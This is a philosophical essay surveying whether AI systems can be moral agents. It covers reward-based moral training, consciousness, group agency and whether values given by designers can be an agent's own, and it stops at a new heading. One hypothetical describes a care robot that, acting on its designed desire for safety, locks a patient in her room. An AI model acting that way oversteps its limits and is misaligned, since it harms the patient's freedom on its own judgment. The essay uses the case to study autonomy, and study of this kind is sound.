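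The goal is much easier to replace. The formula above is the standard one for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, except that Stenseke calls the reward eudaimonic. If the goal were to have as much food as possible, the same learning rule would strengthen whatever habits filled the agent's own store, and its exemplar would be the agent with the most food on the island. Even praise is a risky goal, because thieves might praise an agent for stealing.

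Don Howard and Ioan Muntean suggested evolving populations of neural networks until a good set of virtues emerged. Stenseke prefers a fixed goal. He objects that their search would be endless and that they give no clear standard for deciding which networks should survive. His own agents have a clear standard only because he supplied it.

### Changing the theory in one line

If a learning agent gets its morality from its reward, we can see how different moral theories would affect its behavior by changing only the reward. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave learning agents rewards based on different moral theories and had pairs of them play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

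The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological agent gets a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Among the virtue-based agents, the equality agent's reward is 1 − |x − y|/(x + y), where x and y are the two payoffs, and the kind agent gets a bonus whenever it cooperates.

Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Suppose also that the partner cooperated last time, and that the penalty and the bonus are both 5. The agents' rewards would then be:

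| Type of agent | Both cooperate | Agent defects alone | Both defect | Partner defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Deontological | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The kind agent gets its full reward even when its partner exploits it, so it has no reason to protect itself. The equality agent gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, although defection leaves both players worse off. White's ideal of least strain between situations has the same fault.

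These theories are easy to swap because the learning method stays the same and only one line changes. But the swap can make a large difference to what the agent does, even when no part of its architecture is based on the theory. The designer uses such a theory to decide what to reward, so it doesn't need to explain what a moral agent is.

In 2025 the same three researchers published *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, which applies this method to a small language model. They trained it on the prisoner's dilemma with a utilitarian or a deontological reward. The training could get a model to abandon a selfish strategy it had already learned, and some of what the training taught carried over to other simple games. This is better evidence than a worked example on paper, though playing fair in a game with two moves is very different from rescuing someone from the water. *EudAImonia*, a paper based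 on Christian virtue ethics, proposes using an AI model's feedback to train language models towards virtue, a method related to constitutional AI.

None of this fits White's plan to design the architecture first and let the morality emerge from it. In the programs that run, the designers took a general-purpose solver or learning method and added the morality themselves. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that designers should take a more practical, bottom-up approach and pay close attention to the human practices in which a machine will operate. Robo-teacher's designers, for example, might spend time in classrooms, where they would find it hard to overlook the other pupils.

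White could reply that an agent with a fixed reward is still a thermostat, however well it learns. Stenseke's islanders can become braver or more generous, but they can't evaluate whether praise is worth having. Stenseke considered a system in which everything could evolve, including the reward, and rejected it because it would take far too much computing power.

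## Must a moral agent have a mind, or be conscious?

The simulated islanders in Stenseke's program learn to share food but don't feel hunger. They may already be simple moral agents if moral agency requires neither a mind nor feelings, but if it requires feelings, better learning alone won't make them moral agents. Philosophers have defended both positions, and Semler defends one in between, that a moral agent needs a mind but not feelings.

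### Morality without a mind

The least demanding criteria come from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They begin by choosing a level of abstraction, or set of observable features. A buyer, a mechanic and an insurer may describe the same car by its past owners, the state of its engine and the price of its spare parts, and all three descriptions can be correct. At the chosen level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

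- **Interactivity.** The system and its environment act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its own state without a stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To decide whether it is good, we calculate a number from the features we can observe and agree on a limit for that number. The agent is good if the number always stays within the limit, and evil if any action pushes the number past it.

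One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes around 1960 to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, filled with coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that Menace played. After a draw, the operator puts each one back with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. If a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, the chance of red is 1/2. If Menace plays red and wins, the box will hold five red beads and two blue, and the chance rises to 5/7. If it loses, the chance falls to 1/3. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

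Whether Menace is an agent depends on what we can observe. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to its opponent and choose its own moves, but can't see it learn, so at that level it isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it meets all three criteria. But someone who can look into the boxes and read the instructions finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at this level Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

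Floridi and Sanders give Menace moral significance by imagining it as the hidden opponent in a computer game. If Menace keeps losing for too long, players will find the game too easy and it may fail. They therefore judge Menace by how many games it needs before it never loses. With a limit of 500, it is morally good if it needs 400 games and evil if it needs 600. They admit that this example is contrived. A more natural one is an email filter, which is good as long as it misfiles no more than an agreed share of its owner's messages.

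Floridi and Sanders use a hospital example to argue that a program can be a moral agent. We watch H and W through a camera as they both monitor a patient, adjust her treatment and learn from earlier cases. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. If we can't tell which is which, they think we should accept that both are moral agents.

An opponent may want to add goals, intentions or free will to the criteria. Defenders of the criteria reply that a program can have goals in any sense an observer could check, and that we have no reliable access to anyone's intentions. They also say that a program is free in the sense that it could have acted differently if it had chosen differently.

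They take the objection about blame more seriously, and agree that it would be absurd to scold an email filter. But they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source. To be responsible as well, it must have the mental states that make sense of praise or blame. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but was not responsible for patricide, because he had tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a rescue, even though the dog sees it as a game.

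On this view, we can't blame a program, but we can censure it by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software offers similar options for an infected file. A practical advantage is that we could deal with a harmful program without wrongly blaming a person. Large teams write software and use components from elsewhere, so there may be no individual at fault when it does harm.

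### Does this change the subject?

Floridi and Sanders' method identifies sources of harm, many of which are not moral agents. A strain of bacteria that becomes drug-resistant interacts with its environment, changes by itself, adapts, and can kill people. It seems to meet every criterion, yet nobody thinks it has done anything immoral. Floridi and Sanders could accept this result, since they already count animals and organisations as moral agents, but they would then be using "moral agent" for something much broader than the idea people were arguing about.

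Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, make this complaint in terms of behaviour and action. A program that selects job applicants may have important moral effects, but these don't show that it grasps what justice or harm is. They accept that such a program has a moral role but deny that this makes it a moral agent.

They also object that moral agency shouldn't depend on the level of abstraction. If it did, Menace would stop being a moral agent when we opened the matchboxes, although nothing about Menace would have changed. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* takes the designer's view as the one that matters. If a fixed table controls a program, the program isn't a moral agent at the designer's level, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

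Floridi and Sanders think some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, but that doesn't settle which level is best for identifying moral agents. The designer's view can't be decisive just because it shows how the machine works, since a neuroscientist who knew every rule by which a brain changes might find no adaptability in people either. More plausibly, Menace isn't a moral agent because it has no idea that it has an opponent or that it could disappoint one.

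Their concept is still useful for deciding what to repair or switch off. The problem is mostly the word "accountable", which normally means having to answer for what one did. A program that is merely the source of some harm isn't accountable in that sense, and we need to find out what else it would have to be to count as accountable.

### The argument from praise, blame and pain

Himma takes accountability in the ordinary sense as his starting point. According to Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, it requires two capacities. One is free choice. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next. (Whether a designer's influence on a machine is like the drug is a separate question.) The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which has four parts:

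1. The agent has moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible".
2. It grasps basic principles, for example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally if they have done nothing to warrant it.
3. It can pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun against someone's head.
4. It can apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

Consciousness isn't on this list, but Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose it. His main reason is that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational only as responses to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. He leaves open the possibility that a machine could be a moral agent, but thinks it would have to be conscious first.

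This reason is not enough to show that a moral agent must be conscious. It may be pointless to try to shame a machine that can't feel shame, but we also blame people who have died, and they can't feel shame either. Himma could correctly answer that the dead were conscious when they acted. But if we can blame people without being able to make them feel anything, he needs some other reason why an agent must have been conscious at the time.

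Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, supplies one. A moral zombie would do all the good and evil that we do. It would give to charity, insult people and betray its friends, but it would never feel pain, pleasure, guilt or sympathy. Véliz accepts that such a creature could have moral effects, since hurricanes have them too. She denies that it could be a moral agent, and she thinks the same of algorithms, which already do some of what we do without feeling anything. Her argument comes to this:

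1. Acting for a moral reason requires valuing something.
2. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
3. Algorithms don't feel.
4. So algorithms don't act for moral reasons.

Véliz's example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The person's struggle gives us a reason to help, because we know how it feels when our arms ache and we care about it. For the robot, she says, it is just an instruction. At most, a "value" in an algorithm is an item on a list with a number for its weight. The algorithm also can't judge the purpose its makers gave it. For-profit colleges in the United States use algorithms to find poor people who might enrol on expensive and nearly worthless courses, and the algorithms can't object.

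Véliz argues that an explicit ethical agent, which can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them, would have to be sentient. Véliz therefore treats Moor's explicit and full ethical agents as a single class.

The shopping robot doesn't isolate the effect of feeling, though. Véliz says that it also has no desires and can't reflect on why neighbours should help each other, so it wouldn't be a moral agent on any demanding view. To find out whether feeling is necessary, we have to imagine a machine that lacks only feeling.

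### Semler's reply, one capacity at a time

Semler imagines a team of engineers who can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. She argues that the team could provide each of the four capacities she thinks a responsible moral agent needs.

To be a moral agent, a robot has to be able to act intentionally, which on the standard view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these needn't feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she relies on this when she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and this desire moves her to look for one without any feeling of longing. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but Semler answers that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the same thing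 as the desire.

Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, however, so their cases show only that a conscious being can have some beliefs and desires it doesn't feel. To extend the point to robots, Semler relies on the leading theories of belief, which define a belief by what it represents, by the pattern of behaviour it fits or by its causes and effects. None of these definitions includes feeling. Some philosophers think that only something with experiences can have states that are about the world, and they would have to reject these theories or add to them.

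The robot must also have moral concepts, which takes more than using moral words correctly in simple cases. Semler suggests it should be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions, and perhaps to recombine its concepts freely. For example, a robot that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary would also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

The difficult concept is pain. Semler points out that we have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when we judge that somebody else is hurt. The robot could know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would lack only knowledge of what pain feels like. Nobody has a complete grasp of any concept, and Semler thinks the robot would know enough to work out its obligations.

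Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares "wrong" to "red". Suppose a blind woman has a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can say which objects are red, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Similarly, someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that it would be too strict to say the woman has no concept of red, since she can learn that blue calms people and might even infer from the colour of blood and fire that red suggests anger.

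Semler seems right about that, but the comparison also shows that the woman's concept depends on other people, because sighted people's experience determines which frequencies count as red. A robot that learned the word "wrong" from us might depend on human feelings in a similar way. Its concept would then be partly borrowed, but it may still be good enough to use.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can get home by a quick path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower, safe one. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quick path, and change his route for that reason. A robot could do this without sympathy, because it could learn about people's pain from what they say or from signs of it in their brains.

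Véliz says that an agent must also "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes follow an argument without feeling its force, or do the right thing against strong feelings, and we don't call them unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also interfere with acting well. Arkin expects that military robots might behave better than soldiers because they won't be frightened or frustrated. Semler's reply is probably the safest part of her case, because whether an agent responds to a reason depends largely on what it would have done without that reason.

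Finally, the robot needs moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook, and even give each rule the right weight, without understanding any of it. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding. On this account, people who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it's wrong and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases that are new to them. On the face of it, all of this is reasoning that doesn't require feeling.

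Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires feeling, citing psychopathy as evidence. People with psychopathy can often work out what others feel but don't share those feelings, so perhaps moral agency depends on sharing them. Semler offers other explanations. People with psychopathy may understand morality but lack the motivation to act on it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves by reasons of any kind. Psychopathy therefore can't show what a being with excellent self-control but no shared feelings would understand about morality.

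### Could something that has never felt pain understand cruelty?

Véliz holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain is like. She requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not experience of every kind of pain. Most of Semler's examples are compatible with this requirement. A person can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee without having been one, and why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what an octopus feels, but we have all suffered in some way. Even people born unable to feel physical pain can feel grief and fear. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is to that extent speculative.

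Meeting Hills's standard does not seem to require feeling. Suppose a machine that has never felt anything is considering a boy who burns a cat with a cigarette for fun. By her standard, the machine should be able to explain that this is wrong because the cat suffers and the boy gains only amusement. It should see that the same reason counts against shutting a dog in a hot car as a joke, but not against a vet's painful injection. It should also know what would change its verdict, such as learning that the cat was a toy.

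The question gets harder if we ask the machine why the cat's suffering is bad. It can answer that the cat struggles to get away, and that animals in pain want the pain to stop more than almost anything else. If pain is bad because those who have it want so much to be rid of it, that explanation is complete. But if pain is bad because of how it feels, the machine knows the most important part of the explanation only secondhand, as I might know from a chemist that a powder is poisonous. So the dispute between Véliz and Semler depends partly on what makes pain bad, and people who disagree about that can reasonably disagree about the machine.

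Even if the machine's understanding has this gap, that may not excuse the machine. A boy might have an excuse if he didn't know that cats feel pain, but if he did know, he couldn't defend himself by saying that he had never been burned. Semler similarly argues that we would let a man off too easily if we said he couldn't understand what women face in a workplace because he has never been a woman in one.

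Our own experience is also a poor guide to how bad things are for other people. In another of Semler's examples, Mel has been sad but never depressed, and a depressed friend could fairly object if Mel claimed that this sadness let him understand depression. The small amount of experience that Véliz requires can't tell an agent much about other people's suffering. But it might still be what allows the agent to understand that their suffering matters, and Semler hasn't shown that anything else could do this.

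Semler's last example is a zombie that has injured someone. It can explain why it acted and why the act was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation, so she sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. But the zombie is a functional duplicate of a human being, so it would say whatever we say, including that it knows what pain feels like. An honest robot would say that it didn't know, and it would have to reach its moral judgments in a different way than we do. The zombie example can't show that this is possible. Semler says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who require consciousness, and her argument supports only this more modest claim.

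### Caring, and the "true sense" of moral agency

A robot without feelings might understand that cruelty is wrong and still be indifferent to it. People often help because it feels good or because they would feel guilty if they didn't, and the robot would have neither motive. Semler replies that feelings can't be the only moral motive unless we accept psychological egoism, the theory that everything we do is for our own benefit. Most philosophers reject that theory, and Kant held that we can do our duty whatever we feel. She also thinks the robot could simply want people to be well off. It might even have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying the selfish ones.

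The point about egoism doesn't fully answer Véliz's objection. She can agree that a kind person helps for the other person's sake and not for a pleasant feeling, and still say that only a being with feelings could care about anyone's sake. Semler's better answer is that the robot has desires, in the sense that its goals combine with its beliefs to produce action. White would ask how this differs from a thermostat's "desire" for 20 degrees. Semler can say that the robot's desire is connected to moral concepts and changes in response to reasons, while a thermostat has no concepts. Véliz would still call the robot's desire an item on a list. Semler and Véliz disagree about what it is to value something, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

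Semler's robot fits her definition of a moral agent because it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Some people will still feel that such a robot is not what they meant by a moral agent, much as critics of Floridi and Sanders feel about the email filter. If these critics say that only conscious actions count, they will have to exclude much of what people do without thinking, such as braking for a pedestrian out of habit.

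This argument works against critics who require each act to be conscious, but not against those who say a moral agent must be capable of consciousness, because the habitual driver has that capacity. Semler asks these critics why the capacity matters if the driver doesn't need to use it. Véliz's claim about pain is one attempt to answer him.

Semler also accepts that her argument won't persuade every theorist of responsibility. Strawsonians, who build responsibility around attitudes such as resentment, may conclude from her robot example that purely rational accounts are flawed. Her case is strongest for those who already think responsibility depends on recognising, understanding and acting on reasons.

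### Do corporations show that it is possible?

We blame companies for oil spills and dangerous cars, even though a company feels nothing. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. A standard example in the theory of group agency shows how a group's judgment can differ from its members'. Three directors must decide whether to recall a product. They agree that the company should do so only if the product is dangerous and the company can afford the recall.

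| | Is it dangerous? | Can we afford a recall? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and then draws the conclusion, the company recalls the product, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The decision follows from the company's own judgments and procedures, and we can't work it out by counting the directors who want a recall. List thinks that treating such groups as responsible can also close some "responsibility gaps", in which an organisation causes great harm but its members' combined individual responsibility doesn't fully account for it.

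List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this to machines. Groups and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. If a company can be responsible without being human, perhaps an AI system can be too, and List tentatively concludes that it could under certain conditions. Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency with List, sets conditions for a group's responsibility that don't mention consciousness. The group must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge which is which, and have enough control to act on that judgment.

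But the company's directors are conscious. Semler expects her opponents to say that a group can be a moral agent only because its members are conscious, so she doesn't rest her argument on groups. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject the comparison altogether, arguing that corporations and AI agents differ in ways that make corporate responsibility the wrong model for machines.

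Organisations that include both people and machines make the problem more pressing. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes a future Boeing in which AI agents do much of the work of engineers, managers and inspectors. It warns against assuming that we can hold such a company responsible in the same way as one staffed by people. We generally think only an agent with some grasp of moral matters can be culpable, so we don't think a dog is guilty when it dirties the carpet.

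We can test List's argument by replacing the three directors with programs, one at a time. Once all three are replaced, the same votes still lead to a recall. If the company was a moral agent because of how it turned judgments into decisions, it still is one. But if it was one because people on the board understood why injured customers matter, it no longer is, unless the programs understand this too. Corporations are therefore good evidence that a moral agent need not be a single conscious individual, but they can't show that moral agency is possible where nobody is conscious. That still depends on the question about understanding.

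### An agent that nobody can wrong

An unfeeling machine might be an exception to the common assumption that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders set such exceptions aside because they thought a moral agent that could never be a patient would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but can't be affected by anything. A machine can be affected, but so can a window, and nobody thinks breaking a window wrongs it. A moral agent could therefore fail to be a patient without being supernatural, as long as damage to it doesn't matter for its own sake.

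Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that a machine of hybrid design might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. It would have to identify moral considerations, weigh principles against each other and reach sound decisions in a wide range of new cases. A toaster that lit a warning lamp because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would still not qualify, because it would do too little.

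The second claim is that only a conscious being can be a moral patient, because a patient must be able to consciously notice that something has helped or harmed its interests. A patient needn't feel pleasure or pain. Formosa and colleagues imagine a Vulcan who feels neither but is still aware when someone frustrates his aims, and they count him as a patient. A machine without consciousness couldn't have this awareness, so we couldn't wrong it.

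Formosa and colleagues offer this only as a possibility worth exploring. They recognise that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject the first claim, and they say the second needs more defence than they give it.

The two claims are also in tension. Semler's robot can act for moral reasons only because it has desires. On some theories of welfare, having your desires frustrated is bad for you whether or not you feel it. On these theories, a man whose friends secretly despise him is worse off even if he never finds out. If these theories are right, frustrating the robot's desires could be bad for the robot, and it might be a moral patient after all. We could say that its desires guide its actions without giving it any interests. But then Véliz can ask why desires that give the robot no interests of its own should be enough for it to care about ours.

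Our treatment of companies suggests that we can accept agents that have moral obligations but lack the full moral status of a person. We hold companies to their obligations, but few people think that dissolving a company wrongs it in the way that killing wrongs a person. List allows that AI systems, like companies, might have some limited rights. He also thinks there might be a case for giving them a stronger moral status if they ever became phenomenally conscious, though he calls this very hypothetical.

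If a machine were responsible for its actions but not a moral patient, we could rightly blame it, but we couldn't make it suffer for what it had done. We could correct, restrict or delete it, which is what Floridi and Sanders recommend for a program that isn't responsible for anything.

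## Can a designed agent act freely and for its own reasons?

Suppose a company builds a robot to care for elderly people and gives it a strong desire to keep them safe. The robot acts intentionally, understands why safety matters and changes its behavior in response to moral reasons, so it has every capacity that Semler requires of a responsible moral agent. One day it locks a patient in her room to stop her from falling. The robot did what it wanted, but the company decided what it would want, so we may doubt that the act was the robot's own.

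Engineers would call this robot autonomous because it works without anyone controlling it from moment to moment. Philosophers use the word to mean self-government, which also requires an agent's values to be, in some sense, its own.

### Freedom as responsiveness to reasons

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Incompatibilists think nobody is free or responsible if determinism is true, and compatibilists think people still can be. On Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist account, an agent has enough control to be responsible if the process that produces its act responds to reasons. An ordinary thief would leave a watch alone if a policeman were next to him, but a kleptomaniac might take it anyway. The thief therefore controls what he does, even if the past made it certain that no policeman would be there. Harry Frankfurt, another compatibilist,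 asks instead whether the agent identifies with the desire that moves it.

A robot could apparently meet either condition, although Himma would add that free choice requires consciousness. But the philosopher Alfred Mele thinks an agent's history matters too. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves working all day and approves of her new values on reflection. She and Ann respond to the same reasons and identify with the same desires, but Mele says only Ann is autonomous.

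Many compatibilists therefore add a historical condition, that an agent isn't responsible for acting on values that someone implanted by bypassing its capacity to judge them. If the dean had used arguments, Beth could have rejected them. Frankfurt disagrees because he thinks responsibility depends on what we are, not on how we came to be that way.

### Is programming a kind of manipulation?

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually point to a capacity robots lack, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting robots every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and emotions. They argue that a robot might still not be responsible, because engineers gave it those capacities.

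A new robot differs from Beth in that it has no earlier values for anyone to override. Mele imagines a similar case, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place, and the agent can't get rid of them. The devil hasn't bypassed the agent's judgment, since it had none yet, but Mele still counts these values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots roughly as follows:

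1. A robot needs some goal before it will do anything, even learn.
2. Its designers supply that goal, and the robot can't shed it.
3. A goal that an agent can't shed, and didn't arrange to have, is not authentically its own.
4. So the robot's responsibility is weaker for whatever it does because of that goal.

Learning doesn't solve the problem. A robot that learns by trial and error may surprise its designers, but the reward they chose guides everything it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast such a robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question his life, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot making a similar change, such as getting bored with factory work and taking up mathematics.

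The usual reply is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy. They defend the argument again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). But Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that their answer doesn't address a compatibilist critic. Such a critic can agree that some influences are harmless and still ask why upbringing is one of them and programming is not.

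Mele's later work makes this harder to answer. He imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Gudmunsen reports that Mele expects compatibilists to accept that Ernie is free and responsible, because the origin of his zygote doesn't differ significantly from that of any other zygote in a deterministic world. Fischer agrees, although he thinks an adult whom scientists manipulate is not responsible. So Hakli and Mäkelä can't assume that whatever is true of Beth is true of a robot.

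Parents, like designers, deliberately try to instill certain values, so that can't be the remaining difference. A better candidate is the ability to revise the values one was given. A child whose parents taught her to hate foreigners may come to see the hatred as cruel because she also cares about kindness. A robot with a single fixed reward has no other value to judge that reward by.

This is a difference between us and that robot, but a designer could remove it. The company could give its robot several values and let it revise each in light of the others. Hakli and Mäkelä would then be arguing from a missing capacity, which they wanted to avoid. They could insist that the robot would always have some goal it couldn't give up, but people can't give up their aversion to pain either.

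If the robot can revise its values as well as we can, the only difference left is that its starting values came from another agent, whereas ours came largely from evolution, which isn't an agent. Hakli and Mäkelä don't rely on this difference, because they accept Mele's view that a compelled value need not come from an agent. Gudmunsen's theory does depend on it, although he thinks it doesn't matter whether the other agent intended the result.

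### Gudmunsen's dilemma

Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. On this view, artificial agents normally can't be both, because the methods that make them responsive also take away their autonomy.

The main example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine with a huge database of situations in which people made moral decisions. For each new situation, the machine finds one in the database that is the same in all relevant respects and does what the person in that situation did. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons adequately, but only by deferring to people.

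Many philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference. In an example by Hills, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so, and thinks no further about it. Hills says Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Someone like her might not realise that she should stop eating chicken too. Others say her belief doesn't express her own character. Gudmunsen thinks that the machine is entitled to rely on people, as a blind person is entitled to rely on directions, but that its actions don't come from its own values. Gudmunsen suggests that the same is true of systems that learn from human feedback, and perhaps of language models, which learn from human writing.

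It is doubtful that the Moral Decision Machine responds to moral reasons at all. If everyone in the database had ignored some injustice, the machine would ignore it too, however obvious the facts were. It responds to what people did, which matches the moral reasons only when those people were right. The machine may therefore meet neither of Gudmunsen's requirements.

Designers could instead build values into a machine directly. To explain why this also undermines autonomy, Gudmunsen borrows the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source of an act is the earlier factor most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. When you drive home, the causal source is normally your decision, because in most circumstances you would go if you decided to and stay if you didn't. Gudmunsen's historical condition is that an agent doesn't act autonomously if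 another agent's action is the causal source of its act.

Suppose designers can make a robot honest or dishonest, and we could run each version through a hundred different lives. If the honest version stays honest in 98 of them and the dishonest version keeps lying in 97, the designers' choice is probably the causal source of the robot's behavior. If each version turns out honest in about half of its lives, the causal source must be something else.

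Even a designer who wants to build a free agent has to decide what it can sense, do and want. The designer could have a computer pick the agent's desires at random from a list, but someone has to write the list. Gudmunsen doubts that the agent would be coherent if the computer also made up the desires at random.

Gudmunsen's solution is evolution. In artificial life, a field that studies evolving programs, simulated organisms reproduce, mutate and compete. In one system, Avida, each organism is a list of instructions, and copying it sometimes introduces random changes. Clune and colleagues gave Avida's organisms the chance to evolve a tendency to help others with similar instructions, though each act of help harmed the helper. Organisms that evolved this tendency did better than those that helped nobody and those that helped everyone.

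Gudmunsen doesn't regard Avida's organisms as autonomous, because researchers chose their environment and possible mutations in order to test a hypothesis. To be autonomous, the organisms would need to evolve in a much more open-ended world. Gudmunsen thinks they would then have a good chance of becoming as responsive to moral reasons as chimpanzees. They would be less likely to develop moral concepts, which only one species on Earth has done. Designers might have to supply the concepts, and Gudmunsen admits that this could interfere with autonomy, so the dilemma could return.

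It is also unclear why values should be more our own because no agent gave them to us. Mele imagines that Beth gets Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field rather than from the dean's brainwashers. He thinks she loses her autonomy in this case too, but Gudmunsen's condition implies that she keeps it, and Gudmunsen accepts this. That is hard to believe, because Beth loses the same values and has just as little say in both cases. We can blame the dean in the original case, but Beth may still be responsible for what she does afterwards, just as an assassin and the man who hired him can both be guilty.

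Gudmunsen's condition also seems to imply that if a company didn't care what its robot valued and left its values to chance, the robot could be more autonomous than one whose makers had thought hard about them. Having many values that can correct one another would be a good reason to call an agent free, and evolution might well produce such an agent. But the reason would be equally good if a designer had produced the same agent.

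### Acting for the right reasons

An agent can do the right thing for a bad reason, as when someone rescues a swimmer just for the reward. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines can't act for the right reasons, and that this counts against weapons that choose their own targets.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser first argue that a machine can't reproduce human moral judgment because no list of rules could capture it. Gudmunsen answers arguments of this kind with the Moral Decision Machine, which works from cases. Their second argument is that machines can't act for reasons. On one common theory, acting for a reason means acting because of a belief and a desire. On another, it means treating some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think machines can do neither, so their argument would apply even to a weapon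 that made exactly the decisions a good soldier would make.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the harm he does. They think we should be uneasy about the weapon for the same reason many people would be uneasy about sending this soldier to fight. They don't regard this objection as decisive, because a weapon that saved enough lives might still be worth using.

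Their claim about machines depends on what beliefs and desires are. On the functional theories Semler relies on, a machine could have both, and it could also treat an injury as a reason against an act. The comparison with the soldier is questionable too. He lacks a concern for others that we expect people to have. An ordinary missile also lacks it, but we don't object to missiles on that ground. We ask what reasons people had for firing them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that when a weapon chooses its own targets, perhaps nobody had a reason to kill the particular person it kills. That reply has some force if commanders send the weapon into a city with broad instructions, but less if they have already picked out a tank as the target.

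We can also ask whether a machine is following a reason or only a sign of one. Suppose a military robot holds its fire when people raise their hands. It may have learned that raised hands mean "don't shoot", or it may hold its fire because they are no longer a threat and have put themselves at its mercy. To find out, we could have someone surrender in a way the robot has never seen, such as lying down and throwing away a rifle. A robot that had learned only the sign would shoot. If the robot held its fire in many such cases, we would have some evidence that it was responding to the surrender itself, though Véliz would still say that it didn't care about the person.

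### Must a moral agent be able to do wrong?

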